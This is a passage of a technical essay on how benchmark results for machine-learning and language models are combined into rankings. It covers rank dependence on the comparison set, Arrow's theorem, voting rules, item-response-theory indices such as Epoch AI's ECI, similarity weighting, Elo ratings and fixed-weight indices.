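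Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, holds that a gain from 96% to 98% accuracy seems more important than one from 76% to 78%. On this view, a model that scores 76% and 98% on two datasets is better than one that scores 78% and 96%, although both average 87%. This gives more weight to points near a perfect score, as a geometric mean of errors does.

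Wainer defines practical equivalence by the probability of winning instead of by accuracy points. Two models are equivalent if they are about equally likely to beat each other on a dataset. This definition has the same meaning for every metric and needs no shared unit, but it ignores the size of the difference. A model that wins 80% of the time would not be equivalent to its rival even if it won by only a hundredth of a point.

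Wainer adds a "local" margin for each dataset to deal with trivial wins. The margin compares the difference between two models with the noise in their scores. This helps separate real differences from chance, but it doesn't measure whether a difference matters. If a dataset gives very stable scores, a difference too small for any user to notice can still be large compared with the noise.

The margin for each dataset can instead depend on what a difference is worth to the user. Suppose the company with the contracts and emails considers two models equivalent on a task if they differ by less than €200 a day. It processes 100 contracts a day at €900 per mistake, so its margin for contracts is 0.22 points of error. For 400 emails a day at €100 per mistake, the margin is 0.5 points. Dividing each difference by its task's margin puts both tasks in units of €200, and the signed-rank test could then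 legitimately average them. But a company that can set its margins this way already knows what a point of error costs on each task, so it can add up the costs without using ranks.

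## How rankings change with the set of models compared

Ranks don't need a shared unit, but they make the order of two models depend on which other models take part. Suppose three models have these accuracies on five datasets:

| | Datasets 1 to 3 | Datasets 4 and 5 | Mean accuracy | Average rank without C | Average rank with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 82.0% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 80% | 74% | 77.6% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
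| C | 60% | 72% | 64.8% | | 2.6 |

A beats B on three of the five datasets, so it leads on average rank, 1.4 to 1.6. C comes last on those three datasets and falls between B and A on the other two. Adding C worsens A's average rank to 1.8 and leaves B's at 1.6, so B now leads. A still beats B on three datasets, and its mean accuracy remains 4.4 points higher. C is worse than B on every dataset, so nobody would have reason to choose it.

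If there are no ties, a model's average rank is 1 plus, for each other model, the share of datasets on which that other model beats it:

average rank of A = 1 + 0.4 (B beats A) + 0.4 (C beats A) = 1.8

average rank of B = 1 + 0.6 (A beats B) + 0 (C beats B) = 1.6

With 20 models, the direct comparison between A and B is only one of the 19 pairwise comparisons that determine each model's average rank. The other 18 can easily outweigh it. Average rank counts a win over any model equally, including models that nobody would use. Mean win rate does too, since it ranks the models in the same order.

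### Weaker variants

Researchers who propose a new method often test weaker variants of it too. Benavoli and colleagues, in their critique of tests based on average ranks, describe how including these variants can make the new method look better. On datasets where it beats an established rival, its variants may also beat the rival and push the rival down several places. Where the rival wins, the new method still comes second, ahead of its variants.

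Suppose the new method beats its rival on 40% of the datasets. Its average rank is 1.6 however many variants are included. The rival's average rank is 1.4 without variants but 1.8 with one, so a single variant puts the new method ahead. With nine variants, a new method that wins on only 10% of the datasets still leads, with an average rank of 1.9 against the rival's 2.0.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues found reversals like this among real time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. InceptionTime, a neural network, had a better average rank than DrCIF, which works on intervals of the series. When they replaced ResNet, a weaker neural network, with STSF, a weaker interval method, DrCIF moved ahead of InceptionTime and the difference between the two became statistically significant. A researcher could make that swap without intending to favour either classifier.

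### Significance tests that depend on other models

The Nemenyi test, which compares the gap between two average ranks with a critical difference, has the same weakness. Benavoli and colleagues call tests of this type mean-ranks tests, and tried one on seven classifiers and 54 datasets. They compared hidden naive Bayes with naive Bayes ten times, each time ranking them alongside a different pair of the other five classifiers. The difference was significant in seven of the ten comparisons, including the one with J48 and AODE, but not in the one with J48 and grafted J48. The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.0002 every time, because it uses only the results of the two classifiers being compared.

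Only four of the 21 conclusions about pairs of classifiers depended on which other classifiers were included, but a reader of a single study can't tell which ones.

The mean-ranks test can also show a difference where there is none. In an artificial example from Benavoli and colleagues, model A scores 50% on ten datasets and 80% on ten others, while model B does the reverse. The sign, Wilcoxon and t-tests all give a p-value of 1. When three other models are added to the comparison, the average ranks of A and B differ by 1.5. This exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so the difference counts as significant under the mean-ranks test.

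The mean-ranks test can also miss real differences. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 20 datasets on which model B's scores averaged 1.5 standard deviations above model A's, and included three other models that were far better than both. The sign test detected the difference between A and B with a probability of 0.94, while the mean-ranks test detected it with a probability of 0.046.

The three strong models almost always take the first three places, so adding them barely changes the difference in mean rank between A and B. But the critical difference grows with the number of models, by a factor of √5 when there are five instead of two. On 20 datasets, B has to beat A on about 15 to be significantly better by the sign test, but on all 20 by the mean-ranks test. B has about an 86% chance of beating A on any one dataset, so it is unlikely to win on all 20.

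Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each pair of models with the sign test or the Wilcoxon test and correcting for the number of comparisons. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues point out that this correction makes the result for a pair depend on the other models again, because Holm's thresholds depend on the number of pairs and the rank of each p-value.

In their results, MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime have a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.0149. When five classifiers are compared, this is the seventh smallest of ten p-values, so the threshold is 0.05/4 = 0.0125 and the difference is not significant. Without InceptionTime, the same p-value is the fifth smallest of six, so the threshold is 0.05/2 = 0.025 and the difference is significant, although neither model's results have changed.

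Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues also compared four classifiers, DrCIF, HC2, Hydra and MultiROCKET, alongside every possible set of four others from a pool of 19. Across the 3,876 sets, there were four different patterns of significant differences among the original four classifiers, and no pattern appeared in more than half of the sets.

They conclude that researchers should drop the correction because the risk of error matters for each pair, not for the study as a whole. They add that the correction helps anybody who wants to claim that a new method is "not significantly worse" than the best one, since adding models makes a significant difference harder to find. The correction would also have to count every version the researchers tried and abandoned, which is rarely feasible.

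These are good objections, but without a correction, testing all 276 pairs of their 24 classifiers would produce about 14 false alarms if the classifiers were all equally good. This matters less to readers who treat the p-values only as descriptions, as Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues recommend, but readers who see a result in bold may not treat them that way.

### The Multiple Comparison Matrix

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose the Multiple Comparison Matrix as a replacement for the critical difference diagram. It is a grid with a row and a column for each model. Each cell gives the mean difference between two models, the number of wins, ties and losses, and the Wilcoxon p-value, in bold if it is below 5%. The row for MultiROCKET contains these results:

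| Compared with | Mean difference in accuracy | Wins, ties, losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | +1.19 points | 63, 10, 35 | 0.0023 |
| H-InceptionTime | +1.27 points | 60, 12, 36 | 0.0149 |
| InceptionTime | +1.60 points | 65, 9, 34 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet | +4.43 points | 78, 6, 24 | 0.0001 or less |

Each cell in the matrix depends only on the results of the two models it compares, so two studies that use the same results will report the same comparison. The matrix also shows the size of a difference next to the number of wins, which average ranks leave out.

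By default, the matrix orders the models by their mean score. Webb had questioned whether error rates are commensurable, but by co-authoring the matrix he concedes that mean scores give a more useful order than average ranks, at least for arranging a table. A model's mean score depends only on its own results, so adding a third model cannot change the order of the other two.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues argue for ordering models by their mean accuracy because the order of two models then stays the same when other models are added or removed. This argument doesn't require a point of accuracy to be worth the same on every dataset, since a geometric mean of error rates or a median would be just as stable. They also want readers to pay less attention to any overall order and more to the pairwise comparisons. But the mean difference in each cell of their comparison matrix is in accuracy points,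 so anyone who doubts that those points are comparable across datasets has to rely on the win counts and p-values.

Adding or removing models doesn't change how the others are ordered by mean score, but changing the datasets can. The comparison covers 108 of the archive's 128 datasets. The other 20 were left out, mostly because their series had missing values or different lengths.

### Arrow's theorem

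The instability of average ranks is not a defect that a cleverer formula can remove. Arrow, an economist, proved in 1950 that no way of combining voters' rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating datasets as voters and models as candidates. It covers ordinal benchmarks, which use only the order of the models on each dataset. With at least three datasets and three models, no ordinal benchmark can meet all four of these conditions:

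- **Non-dictatorship:** no single dataset decides the order of every pair of models.
- **Pareto efficiency:** a model that is better on every dataset ranks higher overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two models depends only on which of them is better on each dataset.
- **Universality:** the method produces a ranking for every possible combination of results.

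A simplified version of the proof, with three datasets, shows where the conflict comes from. If the method treats all datasets alike and all models alike, and independence holds, the order of two models can depend only on how many datasets each wins. The method must therefore treat every 2–1 split the same way.

Suppose three models rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on the first dataset, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three datasets. If the model that wins on two datasets ranks higher, A is above B, B is above C and C is above A, which is a cycle, not a ranking. If the loser ranks higher, the result is the same cycle in reverse.

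The remaining option is to call every 2–1 split a tie. Suppose the models rank A, B, C on the first dataset, B, C, A on the second and B, A, C on the third. A splits 2–1 with both B and C, so it ties with each of them, and B and C must also be tied. But B beats C on all three datasets, so Pareto efficiency puts B above C, and this option fails like the others. Arrow's full theorem is stronger because it assumes only that no dataset is a dictator, and doesn't require equal treatment.

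Average rank meets every condition except independence. Majority ranking, which places A above B if A wins on more datasets, meets every condition except universality, because it gives no ranking when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The theorem does not apply to mean scores because they use the size of the differences between models as well as their order. With mean scores, the order of A and B depends only on their own scores, but the size of a difference is useful only if it is comparable across datasets. Using ranks avoids this commensurability assumption, but the resulting ranking depends on which models are compared.

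Another option is the geometric mean of error rates, which also doesn't depend on the comparison set, though it has its own exchange rate, as explained earlier.

### How sensitive real benchmarks are

Arrow's theorem shows that instability is possible, but not how large it is in practice. Zhang and Hardt tried to measure it on eleven ordinal benchmarks that rank by mean win rate. Three came from HELM and seven from HEIM, its counterpart for image generators. They ranked the best fifth of the models against one another, then searched for the set of weaker models whose addition would change that ranking the most.

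On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved by at least half the length of the ranking. On a HEIM benchmark for image aesthetics, 40% of the pairs of top models changed order. HEIM includes only 26 models, so its top fifth is about five models, and a move of two places is half the length of their ranking.

Zhang and Hardt also tested seven benchmarks that rank by mean scores, this time by replacing some of the labels on each dataset with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between the models' scores on that dataset, as wrong labels do, but keeps the models in the same order. They searched for the amounts of noise that would change the overall ranking the most.

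On GLUE, 11% of the pairs changed order. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six very different datasets, 54% did, and 13% still did when at least half of the labels on every dataset were kept.

These figures are close to the worst case, because a search procedure chose the disturbance and, in the main experiment, could replace about 99% of a dataset's labels. Ordinary additions to a leaderboard will usually have a smaller effect. Still, the experiments show that ranking by wins instead of means replaces a dependence on units with a dependence on which models are compared.

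Benchmarks that use means and those that use win rates were both more sensitive when model rankings varied more across datasets. The correlation between this variation and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 for means and 0.61 for win rates. If the models rank the same on every dataset, the choice of method makes little difference.

### Voting rules

If no rule is perfect, a researcher can still choose one whose faults matter least. Rofin and colleagues propose eight rules from elections for combining datasets. One of their examples has four models and five datasets:

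| Place | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | B | B |
| 3 | C | D | C | D | C |
| 4 | D | B | A | A | A |

The rules disagree about the winner:

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Counts first places | A |
| Borda | Gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places | B |
| Dowdall | Gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a point | A and B tie |
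| Threshold | Looks for the fewest last places | C |
| Baldwin | Removes the model with the lowest Borda score, then recounts | B |
| Condorcet | Looks for a model that beats every other one on most datasets | B |
| Copeland | Counts the models it beats on most datasets, minus those that beat it | B |
| Minimax | Looks for the model whose worst defeat is smallest | B |

A wins by plurality because it has two first places, but each of the other three models beats A on three of the five datasets. Plurality suits someone who will use a different model for each dataset and wants the one that is most often best, while the threshold rule suits someone who mainly wants to avoid bad results.

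The Condorcet rule names no winner when the results form a circle. The other seven always give a result, and all of them violate independence. Rofin and colleagues measured how often this happens by starting with two random models from a leaderboard, adding the others one at a time, and counting how often the order of the first two changed. These are the averages over 50 repetitions:

| Method | GLUE (30 models) | SuperGLUE (22 models) |
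|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 4.2 |

Minimax and plurality look fairly stable partly because they often fail to separate models. On GLUE, 21 models were tied under minimax and 25 under plurality, which left fewer pairs of models whose order could reverse. Only six models were tied under Copeland, but its ranking still changed less than Borda's.

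The choice of rule also affects how many systems rank above people on GLUE. On the leaderboard that Rofin and colleagues used, the human baseline was 15th by mean score but second under the plurality and Dowdall rules. People had the best result on several datasets but trailed far behind on others, which lowered their mean.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, argue for another rule, the Kemeny consensus, which chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the datasets. Each time a dataset puts a pair of models in the opposite order counts as one disagreement. In the example with A, B and C at the start of this section, the ranking A, B, C disagrees with datasets 4 and 5 about two pairs each, for a total of four. B, A, C has five disagreements and B, C, A has six, so the Kemeny consensus keeps A first.

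Finding the Kemeny consensus is very slow when there are many models, so Colombo and colleagues approximate it with the Borda count. This weakens their argument, because one reason they give for the Kemeny consensus is that a model that beats every other model on most datasets always comes first. The Borda count doesn't guarantee this. In the same example, A beats both B and C on three of the five datasets, yet the Borda count puts B first.

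On three language benchmarks, the Borda count and the mean score gave the same winner, and their full rankings correlated at between 0.82 and 0.92. The largest change singled out was on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, where the third-best system by mean score ranked sixth by Borda count.

Colombo and colleagues also found that the Borda ranking changed less than the mean ranking when they removed some datasets. The Borda ranking is therefore more reproducible, but it can still give too much weight to trivial wins.

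### Circles in real results

A ranking by majority never depends on third models, so the practical question is how often the results form a circle. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for circles in HELM's results for MMLU. They treated metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters, and each of the 57 MMLU subjects as a separate election.

On formal logic, for example, GPT-4 is more accurate than Qwen1.5, which is more accurate than GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 is the fastest and GPT-4 the slowest. GPT-3.5 gives the shortest answers and Qwen1.5 the longest. If one model beats another by being better on two of the three metrics, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4.

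At least one circle appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. This figure makes circles seem more common than they are, because the search covered every set of three models with every set of three from six metrics, and a subject counted if just one of those tens of thousands of combinations produced a circle.

Average ranks avoid cycles, but the order of two models can again depend on which other models are compared. Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they found a model whose addition reversed the order of at least one pair among the original 15.

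In high school world history, adding Llama-2 to the comparison moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than the other 15 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank on time by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged.

Arrow's theorem assumes that a method must work for every possible combination of rankings, but real rankings often have a structure that rules out the problematic combinations. The best-known example is single-peaked rankings, where the models can be placed along a line so that every voter has one favourite and, on each side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are.

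On the MMLU subject of human aging, the models can be ordered on a line from GPT-4-1106 through GPT-4-0613 to GPT-3.5. GPT-4-1106 ranks first on accuracy, GPT-4-0613 on length and GPT-3.5 on time. GPT-4-0613 ranks above each of the other two on two of the three metrics, so it wins the majority ranking, and no cycle is possible. When models can be ordered on a line like this and the number of metrics is odd, majority ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except universality.

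Gordienko and colleagues describe two other structures that rule out circles. In the first, every subset of the models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks all of one group above all of the other. In the second, any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

They tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 46.5% of them, at least one of the three structures held in all 57 subjects. The results depended strongly on the choice of metrics:

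| Three metrics used | Rankings that are single-peaked | Majority ranking without circles |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The result in the first row is unsurprising because the accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match an answer's wording, so they should give almost the same ranking. The last row is more useful because it shows that majority ranking usually works even when the metrics conflict. It works less well with more models. With nine models, 80% of the majority rankings had no cycle when there were three metrics, but only 58% had none when there were four.

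When no structure holds, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking the majority ranking directly and, if it contains a circle, looking for a model that beats all the others. On 80 OpenML datasets, with accuracy and two running times as voters, only four had one of the structures, but 40 had a majority ranking without circles and another 21 had a model that beat all the others. Where no such model exists, they recommend a shortlist made up of the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

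All these tests used metrics as voters. There is less evidence for datasets as voters, but it is encouraging. In a study of benchmark manipulation, Gordienko and colleagues report that on both MMLU (22 models) and BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models), one model beats each of the others on most datasets.

### What leaderboards do

Two prominent leaderboards have changed how they aggregate scores, in opposite directions. HELM's newer leaderboard replaced mean win rate with the mean score. Its designers had noticed that win rates depend on which models are compared and that small variations in a score could change them noticeably. If many models have almost the same score, a tenth of a point can move a model past a dozen others.

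In 2024, Zhang and Hardt listed MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into numerical vectors, among the benchmarks that rank by mean score. MTEB now uses the Borda count.

### Training on the test data

Resistance to cheating is an argument for ranks that has nothing to do with units. Gordienko and colleagues asked how many datasets a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top of a leaderboard. They assumed that training on a dataset raises the model's score there to 100% and changes nothing else. These are the median numbers over all the models:

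| Ranking method | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

For a typical model, mean win rate is the hardest of the four to manipulate. Suppose the leader of a 24-dataset benchmark scores 60% on every dataset, and the developer's model scores 40% on every dataset and beats half of the 100 other models. Training on a dataset raises the model's score on it by 60 points. The model is 480 points behind in total, so training on eight datasets is enough to match the leader's mean score.

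On mean win rate, a score of 100% counts the same as a score of 61% if both put the model in first place. The leader has a win rate of 1 on every dataset, while the cheating model reaches 1 only on datasets it has trained on, so it would have to train on all 24 to catch up. Because mean win rate ignores the size of a win, it resists this kind of cheating but can also overrate a model with many tiny wins.

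The advantage is much less clear for the models most likely to reach the top, where Gordienko and colleagues consider manipulation most consequential. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models could come first by training on at most five tasks if the leaderboard used the mean score, compared with 0.49% for mean win rate and 0.33% for the majority ranking. On MMLU the figures are 14%, 5% and 5%, with wide confidence intervals because there are only 22 models.

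The study also proves that, under mean win rate, finding the set of datasets that takes the least effort to train on is a computationally hard problem in general. This difficulty gives little protection, since ordinary optimisation software solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks.

The analysis covers only one way to cheat. On a leaderboard that ranks by wins, a developer can also improve a model's position by submitting weaker variants of it, which requires no test data. The BIG-Bench Hard results contain 4,507 models from 718 accounts, about six per account, so families of similar models are already common there. Keeping only each account's best model hardly changed the median number of tasks that a cheating developer needs. It would also stop developers from gaining places by uploading variants from one account, but they could still use several accounts.

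## Fitting one ability scale to many benchmarks

Averages and ranks work best when every model has a score on every dataset, and published results for language models rarely meet that condition. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. That is only about 10% of the possible scores. (Each benchmark is one column of the score matrix here, so it counts as one dataset.)

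When models skip different datasets, differences in difficulty no longer cancel. Suppose nobody has tested model B on the harder of two benchmarks:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Mean of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| B | 85% | not tested | 85% |

B has the higher mean, although A did better on the only benchmark they share. B leads because it skipped the hard one.

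### Filling gaps with ranks

Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, use ranks to handle missing scores. For each dataset, they order the models that have scores and list every complete ranking that agrees with that order. If A beats B and nobody has tested C, the possible rankings are CAB, ACB and ABC. A is above C in two of the three, so A gets two-thirds of a win over C, and B gets one-third. They add these wins over the datasets and rank the models by the total, which is a Borda count.

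Himmi and colleagues deleted scores at random from GLUE, SuperGLUE and two other language benchmarks, and compared the rankings before and after. With 5% to 40% of the scores missing, their method's rankings stayed closer to its original ranking than the plain mean's did to its own, by more than 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The method is therefore stable when scores are missing at random, but this doesn't show that its ranking is right, or that it would hold up if developers left out their worst results.

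The method also ignores a model's other results when it fills in a missing one. Suppose four models are tested on all ten datasets and a fifth, X, on only four. X comes first on those four, while Y comes second on them and first on the other six. The method treats an untested model as equally likely to take any place, so X gets two wins out of four on each dataset it missed. Y gets 3.8 on each of those datasets, because X has a one-in-five chance of placing above it. X's total is 4 × 4 + 6 × 2 = 28 wins, and Y's is 4 × 3 + 6 × 3.8 = 34.8. Y ranks higher, although X beat it on all four datasets where both were tested.

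### Difficulty, discrimination and ability

Exam boards have the same problem when students sit different papers. Their solution is item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together. Applied to whole benchmarks, it gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a discrimination α, also called its slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

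A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with ability around that point.

In the example above, suppose both slopes are 1. A scores 90% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 2.20 units above that benchmark's difficulty. It scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, and the hard benchmark is 2.20 units harder than the easy one. B scores 85% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 1.73 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 0.46 below the hard one's. B should therefore score about 39% on the hard benchmark. Its mean over both would be 62%, compared with 70% for A.

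This estimate depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 3, B's expected score on it would be 20%. A's scores alone don't determine the slope, so the method needs scores from several models on both benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the original version, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Item response theory normally uses the answer to each question, but Epoch AI used each benchmark's overall score because many benchmarks don't publish individual answers.

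The researchers then chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared errors in the predicted scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope, so the researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65.

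In ten-fold cross-validation, the fitted model explained 86% of the variance in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Some errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

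The current version estimates a range of plausible values instead of a single best fit. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end provide little information about ability. It also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two.

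The fit handles missing scores better than a plain average, but it can't correct for scores that developers chose not to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick scores, and tries to limit the effect by adding its own tests and results from independent leaderboards.

### What a unit of ability is worth

The index converts every score to one scale, but this may not fully solve the commensurability problem. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The data can't establish this, because other scales fit them just as well.

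Replace each ability C with θ = e^C and each difficulty D with δ = e^D. The formula becomes

expected score = θ^α / (θ^α + δ^α)

which gives exactly the same predictions. On the original scale, the step from GPT-4.5 (2.09) to GPT-5 is 14% larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. On the new one it is 94% larger. The order of the models is the same on both scales, but the sizes of the gaps depend on which one we choose.

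This matters for claims about the speed of progress. The Rosetta Stone paper found that the ability of leading models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. On a scale that compressed the upper end, the same progress could look steady. The paper's detection method also found acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

The shape of the curve is uncertain too. The researchers tried replacing it with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores equally well, explaining 87% of the variance. Going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark takes 3.7 times as much extra ability as going from 50% to 55% under the original curve, but the same amount under the straight line.

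A better argument for the scale is that it predicts something outside the benchmarks. The researchers compared abilities with time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone. On the fitted line, the time horizon doubles with about every 0.19 units of ability. The user still has to decide whether going from one hour to two is worth as much as going from ten to twenty.

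The index also implies how much a gain on one benchmark counts relative to a gain on another, which can change the ranking. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21.

| Ability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
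| 150 | 59% | 72% |

For a model that scores about 50% on both benchmarks, one point on ARC-AGI raises the estimated ability roughly 2.6 times as much as one point on WeirdML, if the benchmarks are equally noisy. If one such model leads another by 4 points on WeirdML but trails by 2 on ARC-AGI, it ranks higher on the plain mean but lower on the index.

The index gives ARC-AGI more weight because its scores separate models of similar ability more sharply. That is a good reason if the goal is to estimate a shared ability, but it doesn't make an ARC-AGI point more valuable to someone who wants help with machine-learning code.

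Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but these don't have a common unit either. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each is rescaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A reader can therefore see that a model is better at mathematics than its general score suggests, but not whether models have improved faster in mathematics than in software engineering.

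### Repeated and related benchmarks

As with a macro-average, splitting a benchmark in two doubles its weight in the fit. Lin and Lin try to prevent this. They fit a curve for each benchmark, as Epoch AI does, and then reduce the weight of benchmarks with similar descriptions:

weight = 1 / (sum of the benchmark's similarities to every benchmark in the list, including itself)

A language model converts each description into a vector, and the similarity between two vectors runs from 1 for identical descriptions towards 0 for unrelated ones. A benchmark unlike any other has a weight of 1. Five identical listings each have a weight of one fifth, so together they count as one.

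To test this, Lin and Lin added four exact copies of a benchmark to their collection, refitted the abilities, and measured how far the models moved in the ranking. They repeated this for eight benchmarks. On average, a model moved 5.9 places when they averaged standardised scores, 1.9 when they fitted curves with equal weights, and 0.6 when they fitted them with the similarity weights. Even with the similarity weights, one model moved 44 places.

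The advantage disappeared when only a quarter of the models had scores on the copies, with an average movement of 0.76 places for similarity weights and 0.68 for equal weights. If a model was tested only on the original benchmark, that benchmark got a fifth of its usual weight, although the model's results included no duplicates. Calculating each model's weights from only the benchmarks it had results on reduced the movement to 0.15 places.

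The weights made rankings more stable but hardly changed how well they predicted new results. Lin and Lin left out groups of benchmarks, ranked the models on the rest, and measured the rank correlation with the results they had left out:

| Method | Models with at least 3 scores on a core set of benchmarks | Models with at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | 0.827 | 0.765 |
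| Curves, equal weights | 0.840 | 0.799 |
| Curves, similarity weights | 0.839 | 0.802 |
| Straight line for each benchmark | 0.849 | 0.815 |

Fitted curves did better than the simple average by 0.01 to 0.04, and straight lines did at least as well as curves. The test compares only rankings, so it can't show whether the units are equal.

Similar descriptions also don't reliably show that two tasks are redundant. On BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, Lin and Lin found no clear link between how similar two tasks' descriptions were and how similarly models did on them after allowing for overall ability. The weights therefore rest on the assumption that each distinct topic deserves about the same influence, a value judgement that the scores can't confirm.

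### Ratings from wins

Another way to place models on one scale is to treat each dataset as a match. The Bradley-Terry model gives every model a rating, and the difference between two ratings determines how likely one is to beat the other. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same idea:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

If A beats B on 14 of 20 datasets, its rating should be about 147 points higher.

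These ratings can handle missing scores because they account for each model's opponents. In the five-model example, X never lost, so it would rank first. Its rating would be infinite, because no finite rating makes victory certain. Researchers usually add a penalty or a prior to prevent this.

When every model has a score on every dataset, Bradley-Terry ranks the models in the same order as mean win rate, so it shares that method's weaknesses. In the earlier example, where A beats B on three of five datasets and a weaker model, C, is added, Bradley-Terry also puts B first. A rating difference can be read as the odds that one model beats another on a dataset, but like a win rate, it ignores the size of each win.

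Ratings make more sense where no natural score exists, as when judges compare two written reports. Epoch AI leaves benchmarks with such ratings out of its index because the index needs scores between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis includes them by choosing a way to convert the ratings. In its AA-Briefcase test of office work, judges compare models' analysis and presentation. The company also turns checklist results into artificial matches and combines these with the judges' comparisons into one Elo rating. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1.

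### Fixed weights

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index uses published weights instead of estimating them from the data. These are the gains that raise the index by one point, on a scale of 0 to 100, for four of the nine evaluations:

| Evaluation | Weight | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office work) | 15% | 133 Elo points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to software projects) | 15% | 6.7 percentage points |
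| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks in a command line) | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5% | 20 percentage points |

A reader who thinks a point on GDP.pdf is worth more than a third of a point on FrontierCode can change the weights and recompute the ranking. This is much harder with ECI, because its effective weights depend on slopes, noise and the scores of every other model.

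Fixed weights have other advantages. Artificial Analysis tests the models itself under standard conditions, which avoids most of the missing-score problem. Each of the four categories keeps a quarter of the weight, so a new coding test would take weight from the other coding tests and not from science. Adding a new model doesn't change the weights, and the company freezes each model's Elo rating when the model joins the index.

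The disadvantage is that somebody has to choose the weights, and Artificial Analysis gives no calculation of what a point on each test is worth. The index also changes as tests become too easy or their graders improve. After one such update in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly, though the rankings stayed largely the same. An index that covers several years has to link old tests to new ones, and a fitted scale does that better.

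### Is there one dominant ability?

A fitted scale with one ability per model predicts the same order of models on every benchmark, because every benchmark's curve rises with ability. Any reversal of that order counts as noise. This is a reasonable simplification if language models differ mainly in one general ability, which a lot of evidence supports.

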